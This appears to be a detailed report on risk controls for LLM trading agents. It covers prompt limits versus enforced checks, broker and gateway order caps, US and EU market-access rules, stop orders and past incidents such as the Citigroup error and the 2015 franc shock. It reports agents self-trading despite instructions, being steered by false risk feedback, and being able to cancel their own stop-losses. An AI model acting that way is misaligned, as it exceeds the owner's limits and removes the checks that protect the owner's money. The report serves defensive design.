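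*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared a limit written in the prompt with an enforced check in the same simulated markets, a comparison missing from the production record. In one task, the model acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the difference between the two prices, with a decision every 60 seconds for 12 minutes. Every rule breach recorded in the study's LLM sessions was self-trading, where an agent's new order executes against its own resting order. The agent in the example could do this too. With 100 shares waiting to be sold at $99.95, its new market order to buy might fill against them. Regulators watch for self-trades because such trades create the appearance of activity when nothing has changed hands.

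| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as market maker | Sessions with a self-trade | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 10 of 30 | 22.9 lots |
| One-sentence conduct reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 lots |
| Enforced check | 0 of 30 | 18.1 lots |
| Reminder and enforced check | 0 of 30 | 18.7 lots |

Two-sided fills, the smaller of the amounts bought and sold, measure how much of its job the market maker did. The reminder clearly helped, but with only 30 sessions, the remaining self-trade rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. The check removed self-trades by design because it rejects any order that would execute against one of the agent's own.

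The check reduced two-sided fills by about 15% on average across the paired sessions. Most of this reduction seems to come from rules unrelated to self-trading. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on how many price levels the agent could occupy, and only 16 would have been self-trades. An owner who enforced only the ban on self-trading would probably lose far fewer of these fills.

For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, however, the reminder reduced fills by 2.8 lots per session, roughly a fifth, and brought no detectable benefit. The model self-traded in only 3 of 240 sessions without an enforced check, so the reminder may have made a cautious model more cautious. Enforced checks also have limits. Nandi and colleagues found that trading can comply with a set of rules and still defeat their purpose.

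### What published designs enforce

Builders who copy a published agent mostly get limits written in the prompt. Wang and Saxena rated their 15 academic designs with FARSIGHT, a framework with four measures of how an agent handles a crash.

| Measure | Full credit | Partial credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees a crash | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Reacts quickly to a shock | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Contains losses | 0 | 6 | 9 |
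| Recovers afterwards | 0 | 7 | 8 |

No design gets full credit for reacting quickly, because full credit requires a halt that skips LLM inference. TradingAgents gets partial credit for a risk-management team that can overrule a trade, but the team consists of LLMs that debate and pass messages. TradingGroup gets partial credit for letting its user set stop-loss thresholds, but it has nothing that detects a shock automatically. FinMem gets partial credit for becoming more cautious after losses, but it has no fixed level at which it must sell.

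These ratings are based on papers, which may leave out controls that the running systems have. The ratings also depend on judgment. When Wang and Saxena had an LLM rate the same designs, it disagreed with the human raters on 53% of the judgments.

Their audit of the seven code releases found that none enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the LLM. Claude Sonnet 5.5 examined each release three times, a text search looked for calls to a broker, and a further reading of the code settled disagreements between the runs. Only two of the releases contain stop-loss values. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. FinAgent contains a strategy with a stop-loss, but the program never calls it. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its release contains neither. Wang and Saxena report in their other paper that some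 options-trading agents have the same kind of gap. One of these advertises size limits, but its order checks never call the code that contains them.

None of the seven releases sends orders, so the missing limits don't show that their developers would trade real money without them. But because the limits are missing, the stop-loss in a TradingAgents report is only text until someone writes code to act on it.

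### Where a prompted limit earns its place

Some limits can only be applied by interpreting text. "Do not add to the position while the company is under investigation" depends on news that can be worded in many ways, and a fixed rule that searches for the word "investigation" would also react to a story about a competitor. A model can judge whether the news applies, and it can take account of an owner's circumstances ("I need $10,000 of this in March") that would be tedious to express in code.

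Models also respond to feedback about risk. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, placed a risk check outside the model and told the model afterwards which of its trades the check had reduced or blocked. The reports changed what the models proposed next, bringing some models' proposals closer to the limits and raising other models' returns. In some cases, though, a model earned more over the short test with a meaningless report or none. False reports also made models excessively cautious. If a model reacts to a false warning much as it does to a true one, anyone who can write into its input can steer it.

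A high compliance rate does not by itself show that prompts work. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports that 97.5% of a fleet's losses stayed within the budgets that the agents had declared, with a single breach of a position limit. The median losing trade closed at exactly the declared risk. A working stop order would produce the same result, so the compliance may be due to the code around the model.

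An owner can test whether the model obeys a limit in the prompt by setting a slightly higher limit in code outside the model. Suppose the prompt caps the position at 400 shares and the code rejects any order that would take it above 500. An order that would bring the position to 450 goes through, and the log shows that the model exceeded its limit by 50 shares. The code blocks an order for 3,000 shares, whether it came from a misread headline or a misplaced zero, before it reaches the market.

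## Setting order limits at the broker

A pre-trade limit, such as the 500-share cap that backs up the prompt, is a check that rejects an order before it reaches the market. The check can run in the agent's own program, in a separate program between the agent and the broker (a gateway), or at the broker. Its location matters because a cap the model can edit protects the owner little better than an instruction in the prompt.

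### Where the limit runs

| Place | Can the model change it? | If the agent crashes | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Yes, if the model can run code or edit files there | It stops too, and counters held in memory restart at zero | The agent's price feed and its own record of positions |
| A separate gateway | No, if only the gateway holds the key to the account | It keeps running | A second price feed, and positions fetched from the broker |
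| The broker | No, unless the broker lets the agent confirm its own orders | It keeps running | The broker's prices and account records |

A limit in the agent's own process takes a few lines of code just before the order call. Wang and colleagues' prediction-market agent uses such code to cap each trade, the total exposure and the exposure to any one event, and to reject orders based on old data or for contracts outside an approved list. In their replay with fixed stakes, these filters cut the percentage loss by more than half, but the agent made a profit only when the code also chose the size of each stake.

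Another design, alpaca-options-agent, runs its risk checks before calling the model. Wang and Saxena write that the LLM receives only trades that have passed these checks, and can decline them but do nothing else. If the model misreads a headline, it can decline a good trade, but it can't place an oversized one.

If the code keeps the day's loss only in memory, restarting the agent after a crash resets that loss to zero. An agent that has reached its $1,500 daily loss limit by noon can then lose another $1,500 in the afternoon. The code should instead recompute the loss from the broker's records every time it starts.

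A gateway works only if the agent has no other way to reach the broker. The gateway holds the login or key, and it runs on another machine or at least under another user account. Over MCP, it can offer the agent the same order tools as the broker and forward only the orders that pass its checks. The owner has to write and maintain it. If it crashes, no orders reach the broker, not even sales, and the owner has to use the broker's app.

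A check can also fail because it uses the same wrong data as the agent. Suppose the agent wants to buy $3,000 of stock while a faulty feed reports a price of $9.95 instead of $99.50. The agent orders 301 shares. A check in the same process that caps orders at $5,000 multiplies 301 by the wrong price, gets $2,995 and lets the order through, although it will cost nearly $30,000. A gateway with a second price feed would catch the error. A position cap of 100 shares would also block the order, and it doesn't depend on a price. None of the 26 systems that Wang and Saxena scored checks its market data against an independent feed.

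The broker's records are the most reliable, and they include phone orders. But the owner can use only the limits that the broker offers. The exchange also runs its own checks. Wiener Börse's *Pre trade controls* lists a price collar, a maximum volume and a maximum value for each instrument, which EU law requires. An exchange sets these limits for everyone who trades there, so they are far too wide to protect one small account.

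### One oversized order and seven checks

The example's account holds 300 shares at $100 and, as before, $30,000 in cash. The agent decides to buy another $3,000 of the stock, which is 30 shares, but enters the dollar amount in the field for the number of shares. It therefore orders 3,000 shares at up to $100.50 each, or up to $301,500 in all.

| Check | The owner's setting | Result for this order |
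|---|---|---|
| Allowed instruments | This stock only | Passes |
| Price collar | Within 2% of the current price | Passes, at 0.5% above |
| Order size | At most 500 shares | Fails |
| Position | At most 500 shares, counting unfilled orders | Fails, at 3,300 |
| Order rate | At most 15 orders an hour | Passes, as the first order |
| Daily loss | No purchases after a loss of $1,500 | Passes, with no loss so far |
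| Worst-case loss | At most $50,000 | Fails, at $331,500 |

The software can stop at the first failed check, but the other rows show how much each check would do alone. With only a daily loss limit, the owner would have bought all the shares. If the price then fell 45 cents, the loss would reach the $1,500 limit. The limit would block further purchases, but the account would still hold 3,300 shares.

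Rejecting the order is safer than cutting it to the permitted size. An order 100 times too large is a sign that something has gone wrong, and cutting it to 200 shares would still leave the account with far more than intended.

The position check has to count orders as soon as they are sent. If the agent's code splits the purchase into 20 orders of 150 shares, each is below the size cap. The first would bring the position to 450 shares and the second to 600, so the position check should reject the second. But if it counts only shares already bought, and the orders are sent within a second of each other, all 20 may pass before the broker reports the first purchase.

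The limit is 15 orders an hour because the agent needs 240 seconds per decision and sends at most one order each time. A sixteenth order within an hour points to a fault, such as code that resends an order because the broker's reply was late. Rejected orders should count toward the limit too. For an agent that owns only shares and uses no margin, the worst-case check is redundant with the position cap, because a share's price can't fall below zero. The check becomes necessary once the agent can sell short or trade options.

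Sales need looser settings, because blocking a sale can lose more money than the mistake the check prevents. If the price falls 9% over five minutes, a reference price just over a minute old is enough for a 2% collar to reject a sale at the market price. The collar should therefore use a fresh price and leave more room for sales, and the daily loss limit should not apply to sales at all. However, the agent must not be able to sell more shares than it holds, less any already waiting in other sell orders. If it held 300 shares and sold 3,000, an account that allows short selling would be short 2,700 shares, with no limit on the loss.

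### What US law makes a broker check

US brokers must run some of these checks under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), is usually called Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule. It applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private market that matches orders), and to those that give customers such access. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), this includes "sponsored" access, in which a customer sends orders to the exchange under the broker's identifier. The rule places no duties on the customer or the agent's developer.

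The broker needs two kinds of financial control. The first rejects orders that would exceed credit or capital thresholds set in advance for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The second rejects apparent errors, such as duplicate orders and orders outside reasonable price or size limits, judged singly or over a short period. The broker must also block trades in securities that the customer may not trade. It must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

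These controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can hand over some of the regulatory checks, but only to a customer that is a registered broker-dealer, and it can't hand over any of the financial checks. No prompt or setting in the agent can loosen these controls.

But the rule's stated aim is to limit the broker's financial exposure. FINRA's *Market Access*, a guidance page from the brokers' self-regulator, quotes a wider purpose that includes protecting other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system. A customer can lose a whole account of shares bought without borrowed money and not endanger any of these.

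In the example, the broker would reject the order for $301,500 because the account has only $30,000 in cash. It would accept an order for 298 shares because the account has enough cash, even though the owner wanted at most 200 more. The check for errors probably wouldn't catch this order, since a purchase of 298 shares is routine for a large broker. Many retail brokers also send orders to a wholesaler. Because the rule applies to market access, the wholesaler may be responsible for some of the checks, and it knows even less than the broker about what one customer can afford to lose.

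The owner can still make the broker's check a useful limit by choosing how much cash to leave in the account. If the owner leaves $20,000 instead of $30,000, the agent can add about 200 shares at $100 each, which is roughly the owner's own position cap. This limit is imprecise, because the same cash buys 250 shares at $80. But it requires no code, and without margin the agent can never lose more than the account contains.

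### What EU law adds

The EU's rules are more detailed, and an owner can copy much of them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms and to firms that give clients direct electronic access, which lets clients send orders to the market under the firm's trading code.

Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must limit how many instruments and markets the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. The firm must then check every order against a price collar, a maximum value and a maximum volume, and cap the number of messages it sends to the market. Every order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it, which prevents a series of small orders from getting past them as the 20 orders did.

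RTS 6 also requires a throttle on repeated executions. The system must switch itself off after a set number of repeats and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. In the example, the system could switch off after the agent makes three purchases in a row. The order rate check wouldn't stop them, because the agent takes 12 minutes to make three purchases and the check allows 15 orders an hour.

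Order limits at the broker protect different parties depending on whose money the algorithm trades. A firm must base its market and credit risk limits on, among other things, its own capital, strategy and risk tolerance. When it trades for itself, these limits protect the algorithm's owner. When it gives a client direct access, it must run its own checks on the client's orders, separate from any the client runs, and only the firm may change them. It bases the limits in these checks on the credit and risk limits it has set for the client, so they need not reflect the client's own tolerance for loss.

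A private person who trades their own savings is generally not an investment firm, so the owner of the 300 shares has no duties under RTS 6. A firm that used the same agent probably would have them. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, counts trading as algorithmic if an algorithm determines at least one parameter of the order other than where to route it, even when a human is involved. Trading would therefore seem to qualify even if an LLM only suggests the quantity and an employee approves each trade.

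### A warning that the trader could dismiss

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's London-based trading firm, made the same mistake as the agent in the example. The trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares but typed that value into the field for the number of units. The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* reports that this created a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks. That is more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

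The firm used hard blocks, which reject an order whatever the user does, and soft blocks, which display a warning that the user can override. At 8:56 am, the software showed the trader a single alert containing 711 messages from both kinds of block, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader could override the alert without scrolling down.

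The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket, or 57% of its value, and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, according to Better Regulation's summary of the case. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges, 24 times what the trader had intended to sell, before the trader cancelled the order. The FCA found that the firm had no hard block that would have rejected the basket as a whole. A single cap on the basket's total value, even one set at $1 billion, would have kept all of it off the market. The firm's monitoring also escalated internal alerts too slowly.

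The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 in its *Final Notice* (2024), after a 30% discount for settling early. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks, fined it another £33,880,000 in its own *Final Notice* (2024). The fines were for the trade and for weaknesses in the firm's controls over about four years.

An LLM would at least process all 711 messages, but it would weigh them against the same misread headline that led to the order. If it can answer "yes", the warning is a soft block. The broker tastytrade has a check of this type for agents. According to Wang and Saxena, an agent must first request a test run of each order, which returns a token, and then submit the real order with that token within 60 seconds. The procedure can catch an order that changes between the two calls, but the same agent makes both, so an order for 3,000 instead of 30 will pass if the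 agent writes 3,000 each time.

RTS 6 allows a firm to release a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the release, and a designated person has to authorise it. An owner can imitate this by making the gateway accept exceptions only from a separate device, for one order at a time. The agent must not have the password. If the agent's order is sensible but above the cap, this delays it by a few minutes, which matters little when the agent already takes four minutes to decide.

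### ESMA's guidance of 2026

The Citigroup trade sent Nordic shares down sharply for a few minutes and led regulators to examine other firms' checks. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* traces the latest European guidance to a joint review in 2024 that followed this flash crash. ESMA published the resulting guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, on 26 February 2026 for both firms and national regulators.

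The law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, reports that hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks strongly recommended. Firms must apply the controls to every order they send to a market, and ESMA considers it good practice to extend the specific checks to orders placed without an algorithm. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* adds that the checks should be cumulative, so that nobody can get a large order through by splitting it, and that firms should support their thresholds with quantitative evidence. An owner can gather such evidence on a small scale by running the proposed limits over the agent's past orders and counting how many good ones they would have rejected.

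The guidance has little that is specific to LLMs. ESMA (2026) says the briefing, which is not binding, touches on AI because trading firms increasingly use it. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes that RTS 6 doesn't mention AI explicitly, but that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. The shortage of LLM-specific guidance matters less for order limits than for most other controls, since a cap of 500 shares works the same way whether the order comes from an LLM, a formula or a person.

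### Options: a small order with a large loss

A cap on order size works for shares because the possible loss grows with the number of shares. With options, two orders of the same size can have vastly different possible losses. Wang and Saxena illustrate this with a put spread. A put gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike. The seller collects a payment, the premium, and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer exercises the option.

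In the example, an agent expects a stock to hold its price. It sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95 as protection. The two premiums leave it $1 per share ahead, or $100. If the stock falls below $95, the agent has to buy at $100 but can sell at $95, so the most it can lose is

(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400

Now suppose the agent reads an article that calls the protective put a waste of money, and leaves it out. The article may be perfectly accurate, because such a put does expire worthless most of the time. With the same $1 premium, the maximum loss becomes

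(100 − 0 − 1) × 100 = $9,900

| Stock price at expiry | With both puts | Without the $95 put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $98 | −$100 | −$100 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The $9,900 figure is slightly too high, because an agent that leaves out the protective put saves its cost. If the $100 put brings in $3 a share and the $95 put costs $2, the $100 put alone can lose at most $9,700. A company's stock rarely goes to zero before an option expires, but a fall to $80 is quite possible after a fraud headline, and the loss would then be more than four times as large as with both puts. The results don't show that the protection is missing until the stock falls below $95.

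The usual limits would not stop this order, because it is for one contract, on an approved stock, at a normal price, and the agent's view of the stock hasn't changed. The check has to compute the worst-case loss of the whole position. This is easy for options with the same expiry date, because the profit or loss at expiry changes direction only at the strikes. The code computes the profit or loss at a stock price of zero and at each strike, and takes the worst. It also rejects the order if the account has sold more calls (rights to buy) than it has bought, counting each 100 shares held as one bought call, because the loss then has no limit.

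Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers also run the calculation for each leg (each option in the order), because the sold put is unprotected until the other leg fills. Taken literally, this would mean that with a loss cap of $1,000, the sold put would exceed the cap on its own, so the broker would reject the $400 spread along with the dangerous order. A better solution is in alpaca-options-agent, which submits each spread as one combined order, so the agent can't end up with only the sold put.

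### How many options agents have such limits

The study covers 26 systems, 22 of which can place orders. Ten of those 22 enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model, and four compute a maximum loss and enforce it before the trade. Thirteen of the 26 can incur an unlimited loss, including six of the eight broker interfaces.

The figure of ten makes such limits look more common than they are. Six of the ten are little-used projects that Wang and Saxena picked to show a variety of designs. Among the broker interfaces and the more popular open-source projects, where they scored everything they found, only 4 of 15 have such a limit. The definition also accepts mandatory human approval in place of a numerical cap, which is how Interactive Brokers and TradeStation qualify.

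Customer approval is weak protection against a missing put, because the customer sees an ordinary order that brings in a premium, with no sign that the agent had planned to buy a second option. Both brokers let the agent draft any order the account has permission for, including uncovered calls at the highest options level.

The scores come from public code and documentation, so a broker may have checks it doesn't describe publicly. One person and an LLM did the scoring, and no second person scored independently to see whether the judgments agreed. Broker interfaces change from month to month, so an owner should confirm the current terms before connecting an agent.

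| Interface | Options the agent can sell | Step before the order goes out | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Only with shares, cash or another option as cover | A review that the customer can waive | Large but limited |
| Alpaca | Only with shares, cash or another option as cover | None | Large but limited |
| tastytrade | Uncovered too, if the account's level allows it | A test run that the agent confirms itself | Unlimited |
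| Interactive Brokers | Uncovered too, if the account's level allows it | The customer approves every order | Unlimited |
| TradeStation | Uncovered too, if the account's level allows it | The customer approves every order | Unlimited |

The OKX, Public.com and Webull interfaces are the most exposed because they allow uncovered selling with no approval step and no pre-trade limit outside the model. A single call by the agent can therefore open a position with unlimited potential loss.

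Robinhood's documents are inconsistent about whether its agents may sell options. Wang and Saxena found a help article that describes agents as only buying options, while the order tool's documentation also lists several ways to sell them. Until Robinhood resolves this, an owner should assume that an agent can do both.

The ban on uncovered selling at Robinhood and Alpaca still allows large losses, because both brokers permit cash-secured puts, for which the account sets aside enough cash to buy the shares. The example's account has $30,000 in cash, so the agent could sell three puts with a strike of $100. At a premium of $1 a share, it could lose up to $29,700, the same as with three uncovered puts. The cash again protects the broker, by ensuring that the customer can pay.

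Wang and Saxena propose that brokers give each agent its own options level, separate from the customer's. Brokers now approve a customer for options based on the customer's experience and finances, which are irrelevant to the software that will place the orders. An agent level that excluded uncovered selling would remove the risk of unlimited loss at all six exposed broker interfaces, without any change to the agents. Until brokers offer one, the customer can request the lowest options level for the agent's account. The agent in the example trades only shares, so its owner can leave options switched off.

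## Placing a stop-loss that does not depend on the model

Order limits restrict what the agent can buy, but they don't protect the 300 shares already in the account. For those, the owner needs a stop-loss that works without waiting 240 seconds for a decision. If the owner sets it at $97, the planned loss is $3 a share, or $900 in total. The actual loss can be several times as large, depending on the type of order, the price that triggers it and how far the price jumps.

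### Four types of stop order

A plain stop order, also called a stop-market order, turns into a market order when the price reaches the stop price. If the stop price is $97, a fall to $97 triggers a sale at whatever buyers are bidding, usually a few cents lower in a calm market. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on stop orders warns that the stop price is only a trigger and that the sale can happen far below it in a fast market.

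A stop-limit order also sets a lowest acceptable price. With a stop of $97 and a limit of $96, the order becomes a limit order when the price falls to $97, and it sells only at $96 or better. If it fills, the owner loses at most $1,200. But if the price drops straight from $99 to $88, nobody will pay $96 and the account still holds 300 shares.

A trailing stop follows the price up at a fixed distance and never moves down. With a distance of $3, it starts at $97. If the stock climbs to $108, the stop rises to $105, and selling there gains $1,500. The disadvantage is that small gains also raise the stop. If the price rises to $101 and then dips to $98, the trailing stop sells at a loss of $600, while a fixed stop at $97 would not trigger.

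With a guaranteed stop, the broker pays the stop price even if the market jumps past it, and charges a fee for taking that risk. Brokers outside the United States offer such stops on contracts for difference, which are bets with the broker on a price. The owner of a $30,000 position in US shares can get similar protection by buying three puts with a strike of $97. At a premium of $1.50 a share, the puts would limit the loss to $1,350 until they expire, but they would cost $450, which is a lot for a few weeks of cover.

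The table compares the results for 300 shares bought at $100, ignoring the few dollars lost to the spread.

| Order | Price slides to $96.50 and stays | Stock opens at $88 and stays | Stock opens at $88, then recovers to $98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | −$1,050 | −$3,600 | −$600 |
| Stop at $97 | −$900 | −$3,600 | −$3,600 |
| Stop at $97 with a limit of $96 | −$900 | −$3,600, still unsold | −$1,200 |
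| Guaranteed stop at $97 | −$900 and the fee | −$900 and the fee | −$900 and the fee |

A stop-limit order does better than a plain stop when the price drops sharply past the limit and then recovers. If the price keeps falling, the order goes unfilled and the loss grows. Someone then has to decide what to do with the shares, and if that is the agent, limiting the loss depends on the model again. A plain stop is therefore the better default for an agent that trades unattended.

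### Which price triggers the stop

According to the SEC, some brokers trigger stops only on the last sale price and others on quotes. The two prices usually differ by a few cents for a large company's stock, but they can differ by dollars in a thinly traded stock or a crash.

The last sale price can be old. If the latest trade was an hour ago, at $97.50, and the best bid is now $95, a stop at $97 has not triggered. A single odd trade at $96.90 would trigger it, even if the next trade is at $99.

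A quote-based sell stop normally triggers on the bid. It can react before anybody has traded, but the bid can drop just because buyers have withdrawn their orders. If the bid falls to $96 for a second while the ask stays at $100, the stop sells near $96.

Exchanges for perpetual futures and similar contracts often offer a third trigger, the mark price. The exchange calculates it, usually from prices on several markets, and also uses it to decide when to liquidate a position. One odd trade on one exchange barely moves the mark price. But the stop still sells at the market price on the exchange where it was placed, which may have fallen further than the mark price.

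An owner who writes a supervisor can choose its trigger, such as two consecutive readings at or below $97. This filters out a single faulty quote, but not an error that the feed repeats.

### Who holds the stop

The agent's computer can crash, lose its connection or go to sleep. Whether the stop survives depends on where it is.

| Holder | If the agent's machine fails | What else can disable the stop |
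|---|---|---|
| Exchange | The stop stays in force | A trading pause, expiry of the order, a cancellation |
| Broker | The stop stays in force | The same, and an outage at the broker |
| Supervisor on the agent's machine | The stop is gone | Anything that stops the machine |
| Supervisor on another machine | The stop keeps working | A lost connection to the broker, a bad price feed |

Futures and crypto exchanges often hold stop orders themselves, but for US shares the broker usually holds them. The New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting stop orders in February 2016, six months after many retail stops sold at very low prices on 24 August 2015. Schwab's *Help Protect Your Position Using Stop Orders* (2024) explains that trailing stops stay on a Schwab server until their conditions are met. Fidelity's *Stop loss and stop limit orders* notes that Fidelity monitors trailing stops only between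 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m. Eastern time. If a fraud headline at 6 p.m. sends the price down, such a stop can't trigger until the next morning, when the price may already be $88. The owner should also check when the order expires, because a stop entered for one day won't be active the next day.

A supervisor polls the price, checking it every few seconds, and sends a sell order itself when the price is too low. This is slightly slower than a stop at the exchange. In a steady 9% fall over five minutes, the price reaches $97 after 100 seconds. A supervisor that polls every ten seconds sells at most ten seconds later and loses up to $90 more than the planned $900. The agent would lose about $2,630 on average in the same fall.

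A stop-loss at the broker is independent of the model only if the model can't cancel it. An agent that predicts a recovery could cancel its own stop-loss with Robinhood's cancel tool. A gateway can prevent this by blocking any request to cancel or lower a stop. It must then handle the agent's legitimate sales, because a resting stop for 300 shares ties up all 300. If the agent submits an order to sell 100, the gateway first reduces the stop to 200 shares and then forwards the sale.

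For ordinary shares, the best arrangement is probably a stop at the broker plus a supervisor that checks every minute whether each position has one. DX Research Group's fleet needed such a check when a code error left new positions without their protective orders. If a stop is missing, the supervisor can replace it or sell the shares. Before it sells, it has to cancel any stop at the broker and wait for confirmation. Otherwise, both orders could go through and sell 600 shares from a 300-share position, leaving an account that permits short selling 300 shares short.

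### A supervisor with no model in it

The developer wjatx, in *mandate*, describes a supervisor that took over all exits for an agent that trades options. wjatx built this hobby-scale project for a hackathon and ran it for a week in 2026 on a paper account, and it has no stars on GitHub. The model runs only a few times a day, and whenever it opens a position, the software records a take-profit value and a stop value in a ledger. Between runs, the supervisor uses its own timer to compare each position's current value with the ledger and closes those that have reached either value. Its permissions include no operation for placing orders, so it can presumably close positions but not open them.

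On 3 September, three model runs failed because of outages at the provider. During the outages, the supervisor closed eight positions within 15 minutes, none of which would have been closed if the agent had needed to approve its own exits.

The supervisor had gaps too. On 31 August the connection to the broker failed for 90 minutes during market hours, and neither the agent nor the supervisor could act. On 4 September the laptop went to sleep with its lid closed. The supervisor ran only in the short intervals when the operating system woke the machine, but it happened to have nothing to close. A stop held by the broker would have covered both gaps, though brokers don't offer one for every combination of options. Every position had a fixed maximum loss, which still applied while the supervisor was cut off.

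The account ended the week down 14.5%, at $85,529. wjatx concludes that the strategy lost money and the controls held, which is fair if controls can be said to hold despite 90 minutes without exits. The people involved were also slow, taking between minutes and an hour to answer when the agent asked for a ruling. The one delay that wjatx measured cost about $1,085. A paper account can't show what prices the exits would have got with real money.

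In Wang and colleagues' prediction-market agent, code similarly closes any position whose loss exceeds a fixed fraction of its cost. Their main replay can't test whether this helps, because it holds every position until the market resolves or the evaluation ends.

### Sizing for a jump

Companies often publish results after the market closes. If the stock in the example closes at $99 and opens at $88, the owner loses $3,600, four times the planned amount, despite the stop at $97. A faster trigger would not help, because no trades take place in the main trading session between the $99 close and the $88 open.

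The owner can prepare for this by holding fewer shares:

shares = acceptable loss ÷ assumed loss per share

A loss budget of $900 allows 300 shares if the owner assumes a loss of $3 per share, and 75 if the owner assumes $12. If the stock opens at $88, the 75 shares lose the full $900. If the price falls slowly and the stop works as planned, they lose only $225.

But 75 shares also earn only a quarter as much when the price rises. The $12 is also a guess, even if the owner bases it on the worst overnight falls of recent years. If the stock opens at $70, the 75 shares lose $2,250. Still, a small position limits losses without a trigger or a working computer, and a position cap of 75 shares at the gateway keeps the agent from enlarging it. The owner still needs the stop because a slow decline can also take the price far below $88.

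### The Swiss franc on 15 January 2015

The currency market offers a well-documented example of stops failing in a price jump. From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. Many retail traders had bought euros against the franc, often with high leverage, and a stop slightly below 1.20 seemed to limit their risk. At about 4:30 a.m. New York time on 15 January 2015, the bank announced that it was ending this policy. *Judgement Day*, a Bank of England working paper by Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018), describes the announcement as a complete surprise to the market.

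The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) later sued Forex Capital Markets (FXCM), a large retail broker. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2016) alleges that the euro fell to 1.1659 francs within seconds, setting off FXCM's automatic "seatbelts", which were meant to suppress abnormal prices. The seatbelts prevented customers from getting quotes or closing positions. By the time FXCM reset them nearly 45 minutes later, the euro had fallen as low as 1.0120. Finance Magnates' *FXCM Announces Massive $225 Million Client Negative Balance Hit* gives prices around 1.0400 for closed-out positions and estimates that anyone with a position more than eight times their balance lost everything.

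Suppose a customer with $30,000 had bought $600,000 worth of euros at 1.2000, with a stop at 1.1950. The planned loss was 0.42%, or $2,500. A sale at 1.0400 loses 13.3%, or $80,000, so the customer loses the whole deposit and owes the broker another $50,000. (The real debt would be somewhat larger, because the franc also rose against the dollar.)

On the same day, FXCM (2015) announced that its customers owed it about $225 million. In its results that March, FXCM (2015) put the figure at about $276 million and reported a $300 million financing deal with Leucadia National that it had needed to meet capital rules and stay in business. Fortune (2015) reported that IG Group lost nearly $50 million and that Alpari's UK business said it was insolvent. Interactive Brokers told investors that a handful of customers had lost about $120 million more than they had deposited. Its automated controls normally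 liquidate positions before that happens. They did not depend on an LLM, but the move was instantaneous and they could not sell at prices that nobody was offering.

Customers could not count on the broker to absorb the debts either. According to the CFTC (2016), FXCM promised in its account documents to credit customers whose balances went negative. But chief executive Drew Niv argued in Euromoney's *FXCM CEO reveals next steps post-SNB disaster* that customers had agreed to be liable in extraordinary market events and that FXCM could pursue some of them. The CFTC also treated the promise as a violation, because its Regulation 5.16 forbids US retail currency dealers to tell customers that they will limit their losses. The same rule makes it hard for such a dealer to offer a guaranteed stop. FXCM settled the case for $650,000, according to FX Markets' *Court fines FXCM over SNB undercapitalisation*.

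According to FinanceFeeds' *Viewpoint on BoE's SNB event study*, which summarises the Bank of England's data, the franc rose extremely sharply for 20 minutes, gave back a sizeable part of the gain over the next hour, and then settled about 10% above its starting level. Traders whose positions closed in the first 20 minutes therefore often got some of the worst prices of the day. An owner without leverage could have waited without owing anyone money.

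As the seatbelts show, a filter that discards implausible prices protects against a faulty feed but can disable the stop during a real crash. The supervisor should instead check an implausible price against a second feed and sell if the two agree.

### What stops do to returns

Even a stop that works perfectly may lower the owner's returns. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, derive the conditions under which it raises them. Their rule moves the whole portfolio into a safe asset once its cumulative return over a set window falls below a threshold, and moves it back after a single period with a good enough return. They call the resulting change in expected return the stopping premium:

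stopping premium = p × (safe return − expected portfolio return while stopped out)

Here p is the share of time spent in the safe asset. The premium is positive only if the portfolio would have done worse than the safe asset after the stop triggered. That depends on how prices behave after a fall.

If returns follow a random walk, past losses don't help predict future returns, so the owner gives up the portfolio's usual advantage over cash whenever the stop-loss keeps the money in cash. For a stock expected to beat cash by 5% a year, a stop-loss that keeps the owner out 10% of the time costs 0.5% a year, or $150 on $30,000.

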